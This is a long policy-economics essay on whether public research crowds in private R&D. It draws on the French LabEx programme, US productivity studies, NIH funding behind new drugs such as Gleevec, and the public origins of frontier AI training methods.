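If Kealey is right about tacit knowledge, publishing a result is not enough to make it useful to companies. Arora and colleagues found that American companies respond more to the supply of trained scientists than to published findings. The French LabEx programme provides some of the best evidence on how far public research reaches nearby firms, and how.

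In 2010 and 2011 an international jury chose 170 academic research clusters from 436 proposals, and the government allocated €1.5 billion to them. In a working paper on the programme, Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues (2022) measured how close each cluster's science was to the needs of each industry. For each scientific journal, they multiplied the share of the cluster's papers published there by the share of the industry's journal citations that went to it, then added the results. For example, if a cluster publishes 40 per cent of its papers in one journal and 60 per cent in another, and an industry directs 50 per cent of its journal citations to the first and 10 per cent to the second, the score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.26.

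They then compared firms in the same local area, before and after the programme began, by how much money had gone to nearby clusters with relevant science. The published version, *From Public Labs to Private Firms* (Bergeaud, Guillouzouic and colleagues, 2025), estimates that each euro of academic research in the programme led to another €0.81 of private R&D. The working paper shows that the more exposed firms employed more research staff and produced more patents, so not all the extra money went on higher pay.

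Knowledge seems to have spread mainly through formal agreements. Three-quarters of the clusters' early reports mentioned contracts with firms, such as joint research or shared supervision of doctoral students. About half mentioned people leaving public laboratories to join or found companies, and 30 per cent mentioned informal contact. These reports described plans, but later data showed that contracts and job moves increased.

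A jury might have favoured clusters near industries that were about to grow anyway. To test this, Bergeaud and colleagues used the jury's grades and the list of rejected proposals to simulate other ways the money could have been allocated. Only exposure to the actual grants affected firms. However, their result is an average over many fields and concerns local effects. If exposed firms hired researchers from companies in other regions, the national gain was smaller than €0.81. The study also can't show whether an industry that spends far more on research than the nearby university would respond in the same way.

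### Whether firms would have done the work anyway

Public research spending can replace work that firms would have paid for (crowding out) or lead them to do more research of their own (crowding in). The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, emphasises that open research often guides companies' applied work instead of competing with it. Crowding out can still happen when the government and companies work on entirely different subjects, because they hire from the same pool of people.

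Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, noted that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists changes slowly. Using census data, he found that federal research spending significantly raised the wages of scientists and engineers, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that conventional estimates of what R&D policy achieves might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. If a budget that is all salaries grows by 10 per cent and pay rises by 4 per cent as a result, it buys only about 6 per cent more research. Companies that employ similar people must also pay 4 per cent more for the same work.

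Over a longer period, more people can train as scientists. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) criticised American policy for raising the demand for scientists without checking that universities would train more of them. Public research budgets sometimes raise both the demand and the supply. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) found that increases in non-defence research budgets led to more doctorates in science and engineering and more working researchers.

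Goolsbee's objection also matters less when the public budget is small compared with the private one. In 1964, when the federal government paid for at least two-thirds of American R&D, a 10 per cent increase in its spending would have raised the total by almost 7 per cent. In AI, where businesses spend about 20 times as much as the government, the same increase would raise the total by half a per cent, too little to have much effect on pay across the field. The more likely problem is that companies pay researchers more than universities and government laboratories can afford.

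Kealey has used official statistics to argue that crowding out is severe. His 2021 paper for the Cato Institute cites a 1998 Congressional Budget Office review, which reported that studies of the whole economy found low or no returns to federal R&D. It also cites a 2003 OECD study of 21 economies between 1971 and 1998, which linked growth to business research but found negative results for public research. The OECD itself said these results were surprising and needed qualification. Comparing national growth rates is a poor way to detect benefits that may take a decade or more to appear, and public research totals mix weapons development with science. The newer studies separate these kinds of spending and allow for much longer delays, and most find that public research raises private research, though by very different amounts.

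### What an extra public dollar is worth

A simple formula shows why the ratio of public to private spending, on its own, can't settle whether a small public budget matters. Let G be public research spending and P private research spending, and suppose that together they produce

research output = (½G^r + ½P^r)^(1/r)

Economists call this a constant-elasticity function. The number r measures how easily one kind of spending can replace the other. When r is 1, a public dollar does exactly what a private dollar does. As r falls, each kind of research depends more on the other. At r = 0, the formula becomes the square root of G × P, so output is zero if either kind of spending is missing.

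Dividing the gain from one more public dollar by the gain from one more private dollar gives

relative value of a public dollar = (P ÷ G)^(1 − r)

| r | Relative value when P is 20 times G | Relative value when P is 100 times G | Extra output from doubling G when P is 100 times G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 8% |
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 41% |

When industry outspends the public 100 to 1, the public budget could hardly matter, or its next dollar could be worth 100 private dollars. The answer depends on r, which reflects how easily the two kinds of research can replace each other. Both the claim that public research is too small to count and the claim that its small size makes it precious assume a value of r, close to 1 in the first case and much lower in the second. That value has to be measured.

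The table also assumes that public and private spending have equal weights. If private spending had ten times the weight, every relative value in the table would be a tenth as large, and at r = 0.5 and a spending ratio of 100 to 1, a public dollar would be worth the same as a private one. The formula also gives even a tiny budget some value, but some research has a minimum cost, such as that of one large experiment, and a smaller budget buys none of it.

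### Estimates for the whole economy

Fieldhouse and Mertens came closest to estimating the return on public research as a whole. They examined postwar changes in the research budgets of the US defence and energy departments, NASA, the NIH and the National Science Foundation. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, counts 218 large changes, meaning rises of more than 5 per cent in a year or cuts of more than 2.5 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens read the documents behind each change and set aside any made in response to the state of the economy, since a recession could affect both research budgets and productivity. They then tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterwards.

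Fieldhouse and Mertens measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not account for. When non-defence research budgets rose enough to increase the government's stock of research by 1 per cent, productivity was eventually about 0.2 per cent higher. The gain became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Part of it probably came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built after the same budget changes. Once Fieldhouse and Mertens removed this part, a 1 per cent increase in the stock of non-defence research raised output by about 0.06 per cent.

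That stock averaged 3.9 per cent of GDP, so increasing it by 1 per cent cost 0.039 per cent of GDP. The resulting gain of 0.06 per cent of GDP a year is a return of roughly 150 per cent, within the published range of 140 to 210 per cent. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth in the business sector to non-defence public research. Their results for defence research were inconclusive. Private research spending rose only slightly after increases in non-defence public research, so most of the benefit did not come from extra private research.

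These returns are weaker evidence about a small public budget than they appear. Fieldhouse and Mertens calculated them with a Cobb–Douglas production function, the case r = 0 in the formula above, so they assumed the degree of substitution rather than estimating it. Over the period, the government's stock of research averaged 6.6 per cent of GDP and that of business 6.3 per cent, so the evidence comes from an economy in which the two were about equal. Most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA. Clancy adds that Congress may have raised budgets when scientific prospects looked unusually good, as after the launch of Sputnik, which would make research seem more productive than it generally is. Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to allow for this using the share prices of innovative industries, but they had only one country and about 70 years to study.

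Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, got round this shortage of data by studying individual companies. He matched American listed firms to their patents from 1950 to 2020 and worked out which federal agencies were active in each firm's technologies. A surge in NASA's budget during the space race, for example, should have helped firms with patents in similar fields more than it helped a food company. A 1 per cent increase in relevant publicly funded patents raised a firm's productivity by 0.025 per cent and its own research spending by 0.031 per cent. The rise in research spending is evidence of crowding in, though the effect is weak.

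Dyèvre compared public and private research using the fact that patent applications are assigned to examiners more or less at random. Some examiners are stricter than others, so luck partly determines how many patents appear in a firm's field. Spillovers from public research, meaning benefits to firms that did not pay for it, raised productivity two to three times as much as spillovers from private research. Smaller firms gained more than larger ones. If the same is true in AI, public research would help start-ups and companies that adopt AI more than it would help the few developers with the largest budgets. But Dyèvre's sample contains only listed firms, from all sectors, and patent data don't capture ideas that spread through papers and free software, as many in AI do.

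Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen followed individual industries across OECD countries, focusing on defence research. Clancy reports that a lasting 1 per cent rise in spending on defence research in an industry went with a rise of 0.08 per cent in its productivity growth. Civilian research budgets tended to rise at the same time, so defence research may not account for all of that increase.

Gazzani and colleagues studied patents that the government funded but private bodies, including universities, owned. These made up about 2 per cent of American patents from 1950 to 2015, but unexpected changes in their number accounted for about 20 per cent of medium-term fluctuations in productivity, over roughly eight years. The calculation controls for the business cycle, share prices, research budgets and other patents. The ranking of public and private patents stayed the same when they repeated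 the calculation with other methods, including one based on the budget changes that Fieldhouse and Mertens had collected. The strongest links were with research funded by the NIH and the National Science Foundation. Patents that the government both funded and owned had no significant effect on average.

This does not prove that a tiny public effort moves the economy, because the 2 per cent is a share of patents, not of money. Gazzani and colleagues put the average cost of a publicly funded patent at $25.1 million and that of a private one at $0.82 million. With about 3 per cent of all patents publicly funded, those averages imply that the government paid for nearly half of the research. The 20 per cent is also a share of the ups and downs in productivity, not of its growth.

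Their estimates per dollar are a fairer comparison. A dollar of public funding was associated with $8.86 of GDP and $0.73 of private R&D over eight years, compared with $4.72 and $0.35 for a dollar of private funding. The GDP figures are rough. Even at a confidence level of only 68 per cent, their ranges overlap, running from $4.60 to $13 for public funding and from $1.20 to $8.20 for private funding.

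Taken together, the studies make it unlikely that public research mainly displaces private research, and they suggest that an average non-defence public dollar has been worth at least as much as a private one. None of them measures r for a single industry, and none covers an industry in which companies outspend the government on research by 20 to 1. SEMATECH, which did operate in a mostly private industry, may even have reduced its members' own research. An average return across medicine, space and physics can't show what public money would do in AI, where the answer depends on what it buys. Four questions help to settle that for any particular kind of public support:

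1. **What did the public body supply that firms lacked?** If companies already had the same thing, public and private money were close substitutes, and a small public budget could add only a small amount.
2. **Could a firm have supplied it and kept the gain?** If so, some firm would probably have paid for it, and the public money may have crowded out private money.
3. **Did it arrive in time to be used?** Fieldhouse and Mertens found that gains took 8 to 15 years to become clear, which is a long time in an industry that replaces its leading products every few months.
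4. **Did it need spending near the private level?** An agreed method of measurement costs about the same to develop whether an industry spends $1 billion on research or $100 billion. An experiment on a model as large as the industry's best becomes more expensive as the industry's models grow.

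## Basic research and new medicines

Governments generally fund much of the biology research that shows where a drug might act, and companies pay for most of the search for a suitable molecule and its testing in patients. Researchers have been able to measure this division closely because scientific papers name the grants that funded them and drug patents cite scientific papers. It is much harder to show that companies would not have done the biology research themselves without public funding.

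### How a leukaemia drug came about

Imatinib, which Novartis sells as Gleevec, treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer in which the body makes too many white blood cells. Its history began in 1960, when Peter Nowell of the University of Pennsylvania and David Hungerford, a graduate student, examined cells from two patients and noticed that one chromosome was abnormally short. They soon found the same chromosome in seven more. The National Cancer Institute's *How Imatinib Transformed Leukemia Treatment and Cancer Research* puts the share of patients who have it at 95 per cent. (The institute, or NCI, is the part of the NIH that funds cancer research.)

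Scientists needed another 26 years to learn what the short chromosome did. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and by 1982 others had found that the swap fuses two genes into one, called BCR-ABL. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Making the Connections for a Targeted Cancer Treatment Takes Time and Perseverance*, David Baltimore's group found in 1986 that the fused gene makes a kinase, an enzyme that can trigger cell division. Unlike the normal version, which switches on and off, this kinase is always on.

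That gave drug makers a possible target, a molecule in the body for a drug to act on. A target also needs validation, which is evidence that it drives the disease rather than merely accompanying it. Several laboratories provided this by showing that BCR-ABL alone was enough to give mice leukaemia. *Proof of Concept to Clinical Confirmation*, a review of trials of targeted drugs, dates this result to 1990.

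The molecule came from Ciba-Geigy, a Swiss company that later became part of Novartis. All kinases get their energy from ATP, so most scientists assumed that a compound that blocked ATP in one kinase would do the same in many others and poison the patient. Ciba-Geigy was among the first companies to work on the opposite assumption, according to *Does the pursuit of scientific excellence serve or hamper translational medical research*, a history of blood-cancer research. Its chemists found one promising compound among thousands while looking for something to block a different kinase. *From fatal disease to functional cure*, a review of 25 years of treatment, describes how they then made and tested hundreds of new compounds.

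Brian Druker, an American oncologist who thought BCR-ABL would make a good target, asked the company for compounds to test. It sent him several at the end of 1993, and one, later named imatinib, stopped leukaemia cells from growing but had little effect on healthy ones. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2019), a health-law centre at Harvard, Druker later said that the NCI paid for half of his laboratory's work in these years, a leukaemia charity for 30 per cent, and Novartis and his university for 10 per cent each.

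Nearly five more years passed before the first patient took the drug. The disease is rare, and scientists who worked on imatinib told NDTV that the company's marketing staff had expected sales to peak at $100 million a year, a tenth of what the industry considers a great success. Novartis eventually agreed to make enough of the drug for one trial, which Druker began in June 1998. By December 1999, white blood cell counts had returned to normal in all 31 patients on a high dose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, approved imatinib in May 2001 after a 72-day review, its fastest at the time (Lupkin, 2026, *How a pill approved 25 years ago transformed cancer treatment*).

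| Step | Years | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the target | 1960–1986 | Universities and cancer centres | NCI, in part |
| Validation | 1986–1990 | Academic laboratories | Public funders, in large part |
| Candidate molecule | 1980s–1993 | Ciba-Geigy | Ciba-Geigy |
| Tests on leukaemia cells | From 1993 | Druker's laboratory | NCI (half), a charity, Novartis, the university |
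| Trials in patients | 1998–2001 | Druker and Novartis | Novartis, with NCI money in the first trial |
| Approval | 2001 | FDA | FDA budget |

The whole process took 41 years, and the trials and approval took less than three of them. Novartis has told Congress that it discovered, developed and marketed Gleevec, which is a fair claim about the molecule itself. Druker told the Lasker Foundation, which gives prizes for medical research, that an enormous amount of public funding had gone into identifying and validating the target. He said he could not imagine industry taking over that kind of general research.

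Gleevec's trials were unusually cheap. *R&D costs for Gleevec*, by Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for lower drug prices, puts Novartis's spending on the second phase of trials at $10 million to $24 million. Because the disease is rare, the company could also claim a tax credit for half the cost of qualifying trials. Most drugs need larger trials, because their benefits are harder to see. Gleevec is also famous because it worked, so it can't show how often public research in biology leads to a medicine.

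### Tracing NIH money to every new drug

In *Contribution of NIH funding to new drug approvals 2010–2016*, Cleary, Beierlein and colleagues (2018) avoided hand-picking successes by studying all 210 new drugs that the FDA approved in those years. They searched a database of medical papers for the names of the drugs and their 151 known targets, and found about 2 million papers. They then used NIH records to identify the grants that supported those papers, and counted one year of a grant's cost for each match between a paper and a grant.

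They classed a grant year as applied if any of its papers mentioned the drug, and as basic if the papers mentioned only the target. They found NIH-funded research on the drug or its target for all 210 drugs. The grants cost $115.3 billion between 2000 and 2016, about a fifth of the NIH budget. Research on targets made up 94 per cent of the grant years and 89 per cent of the money.

Cleary, Jackson and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, extended the count to 2019 and found $187 billion in spending, 83 per cent of it on basic research. NIH money had supported research related to 354 of 356 drugs. The two exceptions were a laxative and a drug that removes metals from the body.

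#### From $187 billion to $711 million per drug

Cleary and colleagues estimated that the NIH spent an average of $1,344.6 million on a new target before the first drug against it reached the market. They then added 3 per cent a year, roughly the government's cost of borrowing, from the date of spending to the date of approval, which raised the figure to $1,630.9 million. Simply dividing $187 billion by 356 would be misleading, because several drugs can share a target and the $187 billion omits interest and failed trials.

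An earlier catalogue listed 1,467 suitable drugs that acted on 515 targets, or 2.85 drugs per target. Each drug therefore carries a little over a third of the cost of its target:

$1,630.9 million ÷ 2.85 = $572.2 million

Research on the drug itself adds $58.5 million, and NIH-funded trials of other compounds that failed add $80.6 million:

$572.2 million + $58.5 million + $80.6 million = $711.3 million

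Cleary and colleagues used two estimates of industry's cost per drug, $1.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Both include an annual capital charge of 10.5 per cent, the return that investors could have expected elsewhere. At that rate, $100 million spent 15 years before approval counts as $447 million, compared with $156 million at 3 per cent. The NIH's cost per drug is $1,179 million at the higher rate. NIH spending per drug is between a quarter and three-quarters of industry's, depending on the rate and on which industry estimate is right.

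Cleary and colleagues' abstract draws a more striking conclusion, that the NIH had invested no less than industry. That comparison charges the entire cost of research on a target to the first drug that uses it. This is a reasonable way to measure the cost of opening a new line of treatment, but it overstates the cost of an average drug.

#### Who pays for trials

Industry, however, pays for most clinical trials. Zhou, Jackson and Ledley (2023), in *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs*, found that the NIH spent about a tenth as much as industry on trials for drugs approved from 2010 to 2019. The NIH spent $8.1 billion and helped to pay for trials of about 62 per cent of the 387 drugs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Industry, not NIH, fronts most of the cash for clinical trials*. Trials accounted for only 3.3 per cent of what the NIH spent on research related to these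 drugs.

### Why a citation does not prove that the money was necessary

The finding that NIH money contributed to every drug is less informative than it sounds. In their 2018 study, Cleary and colleagues found almost 588,000 NIH-funded papers on 151 targets, or about 3,900 per target. With so many papers, a target that the NIH had never supported would be surprising. Many of the papers appeared after companies had started work on a drug, and some probably had no influence on it. Searches for a few well-known targets returned so many loosely related papers that the 2023 study left those targets out of its averages.

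Stricter definitions give much lower shares. Only 10.9 per cent of the drugs approved from 2010 to 2019 had an NIH-funded patent that could keep out competitors, according to *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs*. This measure is too narrow to capture basic research, because a scientist who shows that a protein causes a disease may have nothing to patent. It would exclude most of the public work behind Gleevec, for example.

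Neither measure shows which drugs would exist if the NIH had not spent the money. A company might have found the same target a few years later, or a charity or a foreign government might have paid for the research. Tracing also starts from approved drugs, so it leaves out grants that did not lead to one. In a better test, some fields of research would get extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise, and researchers would compare what companies did next in those fields and in others.

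### Luck near the NIH funding cut-off

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis on the NIH's rules for awarding grants. A committee of specialists in one area of science, such as cell signalling, scores and ranks each application. An institute that covers a disease, such as cancer, provides the money and receives applications from many committees. The institute must fund applications in order of committee rank until its budget runs out.

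A good application can therefore go unfunded because its committee had an unusually strong set of applications that year. Suppose that two fields of cancer research, cell signalling and tumour physiology, each have five applications close to the cut-off, all for $2 million and with the same average scores. If chance decides which are funded, each field would win half of its applications on average, worth $5 million. If cell signalling wins two and tumour physiology wins three, cell signalling receives $1 million less than that average and tumour physiology $1 million more.

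Azoulay and colleagues calculated these windfalls for the 25 applications on either side of each institute's cut-off. Their data covered 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 and American biomedical patents up to 2012. The windfalls did not predict a field's funding in the years before or after, which suggests they did not reflect growing interest in the field.

An extra $10 million for a field led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from about zero to 5.3, and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Simpler comparisons that do not rely on windfalls gave similar or higher figures with smaller margins of error, but they are more open to the objection that funders give more money to promising science.

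The patent count included all private patents in the same area of research, whether or not they cited NIH work. If public grants had only replaced research that companies were about to do, the count would not have risen. Azoulay and colleagues also found no sign that companies had cut back in other fields. These findings are much better evidence against complete crowding out than a citation count, although some public money may still have replaced private money.

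More than half of the additional patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. A company funding research on one disease would probably have missed many of these uses, or not operated in the areas where they arose. This is direct evidence for the usual argument that firms underinvest in basic research.

The evidence is weaker for outcomes closer to the patient, such as new drugs. The estimates imply about one additional drug for every $1.4 billion of grants (0.007 per $10 million), but the result is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 332 drugs in the data could be matched to NIH grants, too few for a method that depends on small funding windfalls. Azoulay and colleagues calculated that $10 million of grants might lead to about $23 million of drug sales. That figure does not subtract the companies' own costs or include the value to patients of living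 longer.

### An NIH with 40 per cent less money

Windfalls can show the effects of small budget changes, but a deep cut could have different effects. For fiscal 2026 the administration proposed reducing the NIH budget from roughly $48 billion to about $27 billion, according to the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2025). In response, Azoulay, Li, Sampat and Clancy asked which past research would have disappeared under a 40 per cent cut.

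Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes a study that used review scores to mark the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 as "at risk". The study then looked for these grants in the patents of 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023. The table combines percentages from MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* with counts from the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

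| Link between the drug's patents and NIH research | Any NIH grant | At-risk grants |
|---|---|---|
| A patent acknowledges NIH support directly | 40 drugs (7.1%) | 14 drugs (2.5%) |
| A patent cites at least one NIH-funded paper | 331 drugs (59.4%) | 286 drugs (51.4%) |
| At least a quarter of citations are to such research | not reported | 65 drugs (11.7%) |

The 51.4 per cent figure, which includes Gleevec, received the most attention, but it partly reflects how many papers a patent cites. If each cited NIH paper had a 40 per cent chance of coming from an at-risk grant, a drug with four such citations would have an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of citing at least one at-risk paper. That is close to the proportion in the table, where 286 is 86 per cent of 331. A drug that cites four NIH papers might still have reached patients without one of them.

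Azoulay and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a citation does not mean a drug could never have been developed without the cited work. The 11.7 per cent figure is a more cautious estimate of how many drugs relied heavily on at-risk research, but the threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, and one essential paper could matter more than ten routine ones.

The method could also understate the damage, because it leaves out vaccines and other biological drugs, research that influenced a drug through a chain of later papers, and people whom the cuts would have kept from training as scientists. In Fierce Biotech's *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, Azoulay said people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally". That seems right, because it addresses a more useful question than other tracing studies but lacks the random element that made the 2019 study persuasive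 about cause and effect. Its best contribution is to show that many drugs are linked to the grants reviewers ranked lowest, so the NIH could not easily have cut 40 per cent of its grants and kept all the useful ones.

### How long the knowledge takes to arrive

Azoulay expects the effects of a cut to begin after roughly 15 years and then grow. Earlier work by Cleary's group supports a delay of about that length. The number of papers on a drug target usually grows slowly, then rapidly, then levels off. For drugs that companies design against a known target, approval comes on average 14 years after the research levels off, and few reach patients while that research is still growing rapidly.

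In the 2019 study, 43 per cent of grants had produced a paper that a patent cited, but even after 20 years fewer than 5 per cent had produced one cited in a patent for an approved drug. A funder that judged each grant by whether it led to a medicine would consider nearly all of them failures. Nobody can pick the successful grants in advance, so it makes more sense to judge a whole field or programme.

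### The industry's reply

Drug companies and their supporters argue that these studies make public research look more important than it is, because private investors and companies bear most of the cost and risk. Companies sponsored more than 99 per cent of the drug launches that Cleary and colleagues studied. The National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-funded research group, cites the finding by Zhou and colleagues to argue that companies spend $10 for every NIH dollar on turning scientific advances into treatments. It adds that trials make up about 70 per cent of the cost of bringing a drug to patients and that only 19 per cent of 248 recent drugs had origins in publicly supported research.

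For each approved drug, about 8.5 compounds enter the first phase of trials, 5.1 the second and 1.8 the third, according to the success rates that Cleary and colleagues used. Companies pay for most of the failures. Tufts CSDD (2025), a drug-development research centre at Tufts University, adds that industry also does basic science and develops research tools and manufacturing methods. It argues that the government would probably spend more than companies to develop the same drugs, because the government has little experience of the later stages of development.

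The last claim is a guess, because no government has tried to develop drugs on that scale. The other points are mostly correct, but they do not contradict the evidence for public research. The 10-to-1 ratio applies to trials, and the NIH spent nearly all its related funding on earlier-stage research. Companies pay for trials, but this does not show that they would also have paid to find the drug targets. This clear division of labour suggests that public and private research are poor substitutes for each other.

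Gleevec cost $26,000 a year when it went on sale, and critics often ask why patients should pay so much for a drug that taxpayers helped to create. A company can fairly answer that public money paid for the knowledge of a target, while the company paid for many failed molecules. That answer concerns how to divide the rewards, not whether the public research was necessary.

### The four questions for medicines

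The NIH supplied knowledge about which molecules drive disease, often before anyone could say which drug, or even which illness, it would help. Companies did some of this research too, but much less than they needed. For example, Ciba-Geigy already had chemists who could make kinase blockers, and academic research gave them good reason to develop one for a rare leukaemia.

A firm that produced this knowledge probably could not have kept the gain for itself. Rival companies have since sold their own drugs against BCR-ABL, an average of 2.85 drugs act on each target, and more than half of the extra patents from NIH grants are for diseases other than the ones the grants funded. By contrast, a company with a patent on a molecule can recover the cost of testing it in trials, and companies pay for most trials without public help.

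The knowledge arrived in time because the industry moves slowly and the biology does not go out of date. BCR-ABL caused the same leukaemia in 2001 as in 1986, so Novartis could still use the discovery after 15 years, though the delay did serious harm to patients.

Public research on medicines needed a large budget. Even when the cost of each target is spread over several drugs, the NIH spent at least a quarter as much per drug as industry did, and its 2019 budget was nearly half of what drug companies spent on R&D. The additional patents in the 2019 study came from extra NIH grants, when the NIH was already the world's largest single funder of medical research. Medicine is therefore good evidence that public basic research can help an industry that spends more, but it does not show that public research with a twentieth of the industry's budget would do the same.

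## Basic research and frontier AI

AI methods go out of date much faster than discoveries about disease, and companies now invent most of the methods they use. Public research supplied several of the ideas behind today's models, but it has lost the lead on questions that only very large experiments can settle. It can still lead where experiments are inexpensive or where the answer would not earn companies much money.

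### The public origins of three methods

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, who developed much of the theory, received computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, in 2025. National Science Foundation grants supported Barto's research, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure Depends on the Federal Government* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents North American computing departments and laboratories. The CRA paper dates the work to the 1990s, but a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson already acknowledges funding from the US Air Force. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which it released 39 years after the 1983 paper.

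Research on neural networks, the layered mathematical functions inside almost all current AI models, also had military funding. The US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation helped fund the 1986 paper that popularised the standard way of training them. Most AI researchers later lost interest in the approach. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation funded by governments and private donors, began a programme under Geoffrey Hinton that brought the remaining enthusiasts together. In 2012 Hinton and two students at Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network. Google hired them and launched a photo search based on their method in May 2013, about nine years after the CIFAR programme began and little more than six months after the contest.

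The contest used ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007. Quartz reported in 2017 that the project had won none of the federal grants Li applied for, so it is a weaker example of public foresight.

In each case, the long delay came before the method worked well, and companies adopted it quickly once it did. However, these are famous successes from a time when companies did much less AI research.

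### Where current training methods came from

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides a more systematic and recent test. It catalogues 36 innovations used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which were among the best models whose developers had described their training in detail. Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of a language model's training. Companies produced 29 of the innovations and academic researchers produced seven.

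Barnett also added up the arithmetic operations in each original paper's experiments. The table shows the estimated computing cost for a selection of these papers, using the formula that Denain and Wu used for training runs and assuming 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Innovation | Year | Origin | Operations | Cost at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, which splits text into pieces | 2015 | Academic | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | $20 |
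| Transformer, the design behind most language models | 2017 | Google | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | $90 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting a model as it learns | 2017 | Academic | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | $40 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to run transformers | 2022 | Academic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | $1,400 |
| Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | DeepMind | 1.1 × 10²³ | $240,000 |
| Ending training on high-quality data | 2024 | Academic | 1.3 × 10²³ | $280,000 |
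| Predicting several words at once | 2024 | Meta | 3.9 × 10²³ | $870,000 |

These sums leave out salaries, failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Even so, some of the most widely used methods in AI came from experiments that a university department could easily afford today. Barnett estimated that eight H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI training, would have been enough hardware for about half of the innovations. Renting eight for a year at $2 an hour each costs about $140,000.

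Taking part in this research is becoming more expensive. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year. The computing that a given sum could buy grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments nearly doubled annually. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $2.2 million at the price above.

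The count of seven academic innovations is only a rough measure of what public money achieved. Academic research can have private funders, though the FlashAttention paper lists the NIH, the National Science Foundation and the US Navy's research office among its supporters. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and Barnett could not include methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had kept secret.

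Some of the academic methods reached products within months. Barnett dates the research on high-quality data to May 2024, and Meta's Llama 3 paper cited it that July. A Berkeley method for spreading long texts across many chips took nine months to reach the same model. DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, used a programming technique that Stanford researchers had published almost 11 years earlier.

Fast adoption does not prove that companies needed the public work. Google researchers published a way to run transformers with less memory five months before FlashAttention appeared. FlashAttention also saved time, but a company might well have found something similar within a year or two. Azoulay and colleagues studied NIH grants by comparing fields that won or lost money by luck, but nobody has yet studied AI grants this way.

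### Basic research inside AI companies

AI companies also do research that economists would once have expected them to leave to universities. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, produced by its models, that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof settles half of one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November Anthropic published four papers on results a Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack does not break the current US standards.

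Arrow's theory does not easily explain this. Nobody can charge for using a theorem, so a firm should have little reason to prove one. AI companies probably profit from proofs in other ways. A famous problem is a hard test of a model, solving it is excellent advertising, and the company has already paid to build the model. The premise that firms neglect basic research therefore fails for problems that help them improve or sell their products, which now include some of the deepest questions in mathematics.

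The work still depended on earlier public science. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues, who were outside experts, accepted the company's proof but said that it had not properly credited the human research behind it. DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, for which two of its scientists shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, also relied on public science. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describe that work as conceived, carried out and paid for inside a company. But DeepMind trained its system on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists had been building since 1971, largely with government money.

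Chesterman and Loy also argue that in mathematics the answer often matters less than the methods and understanding that people develop while finding it. A company can advertise an answer as soon as a computer has checked it. It gains much less from spending years explaining why the answer is true, so much of that work is left for universities.

### Secrecy

Public research helps an industry partly because others can read it. AI companies publish some of their basic research and keep some secret. In autumn 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other developers.

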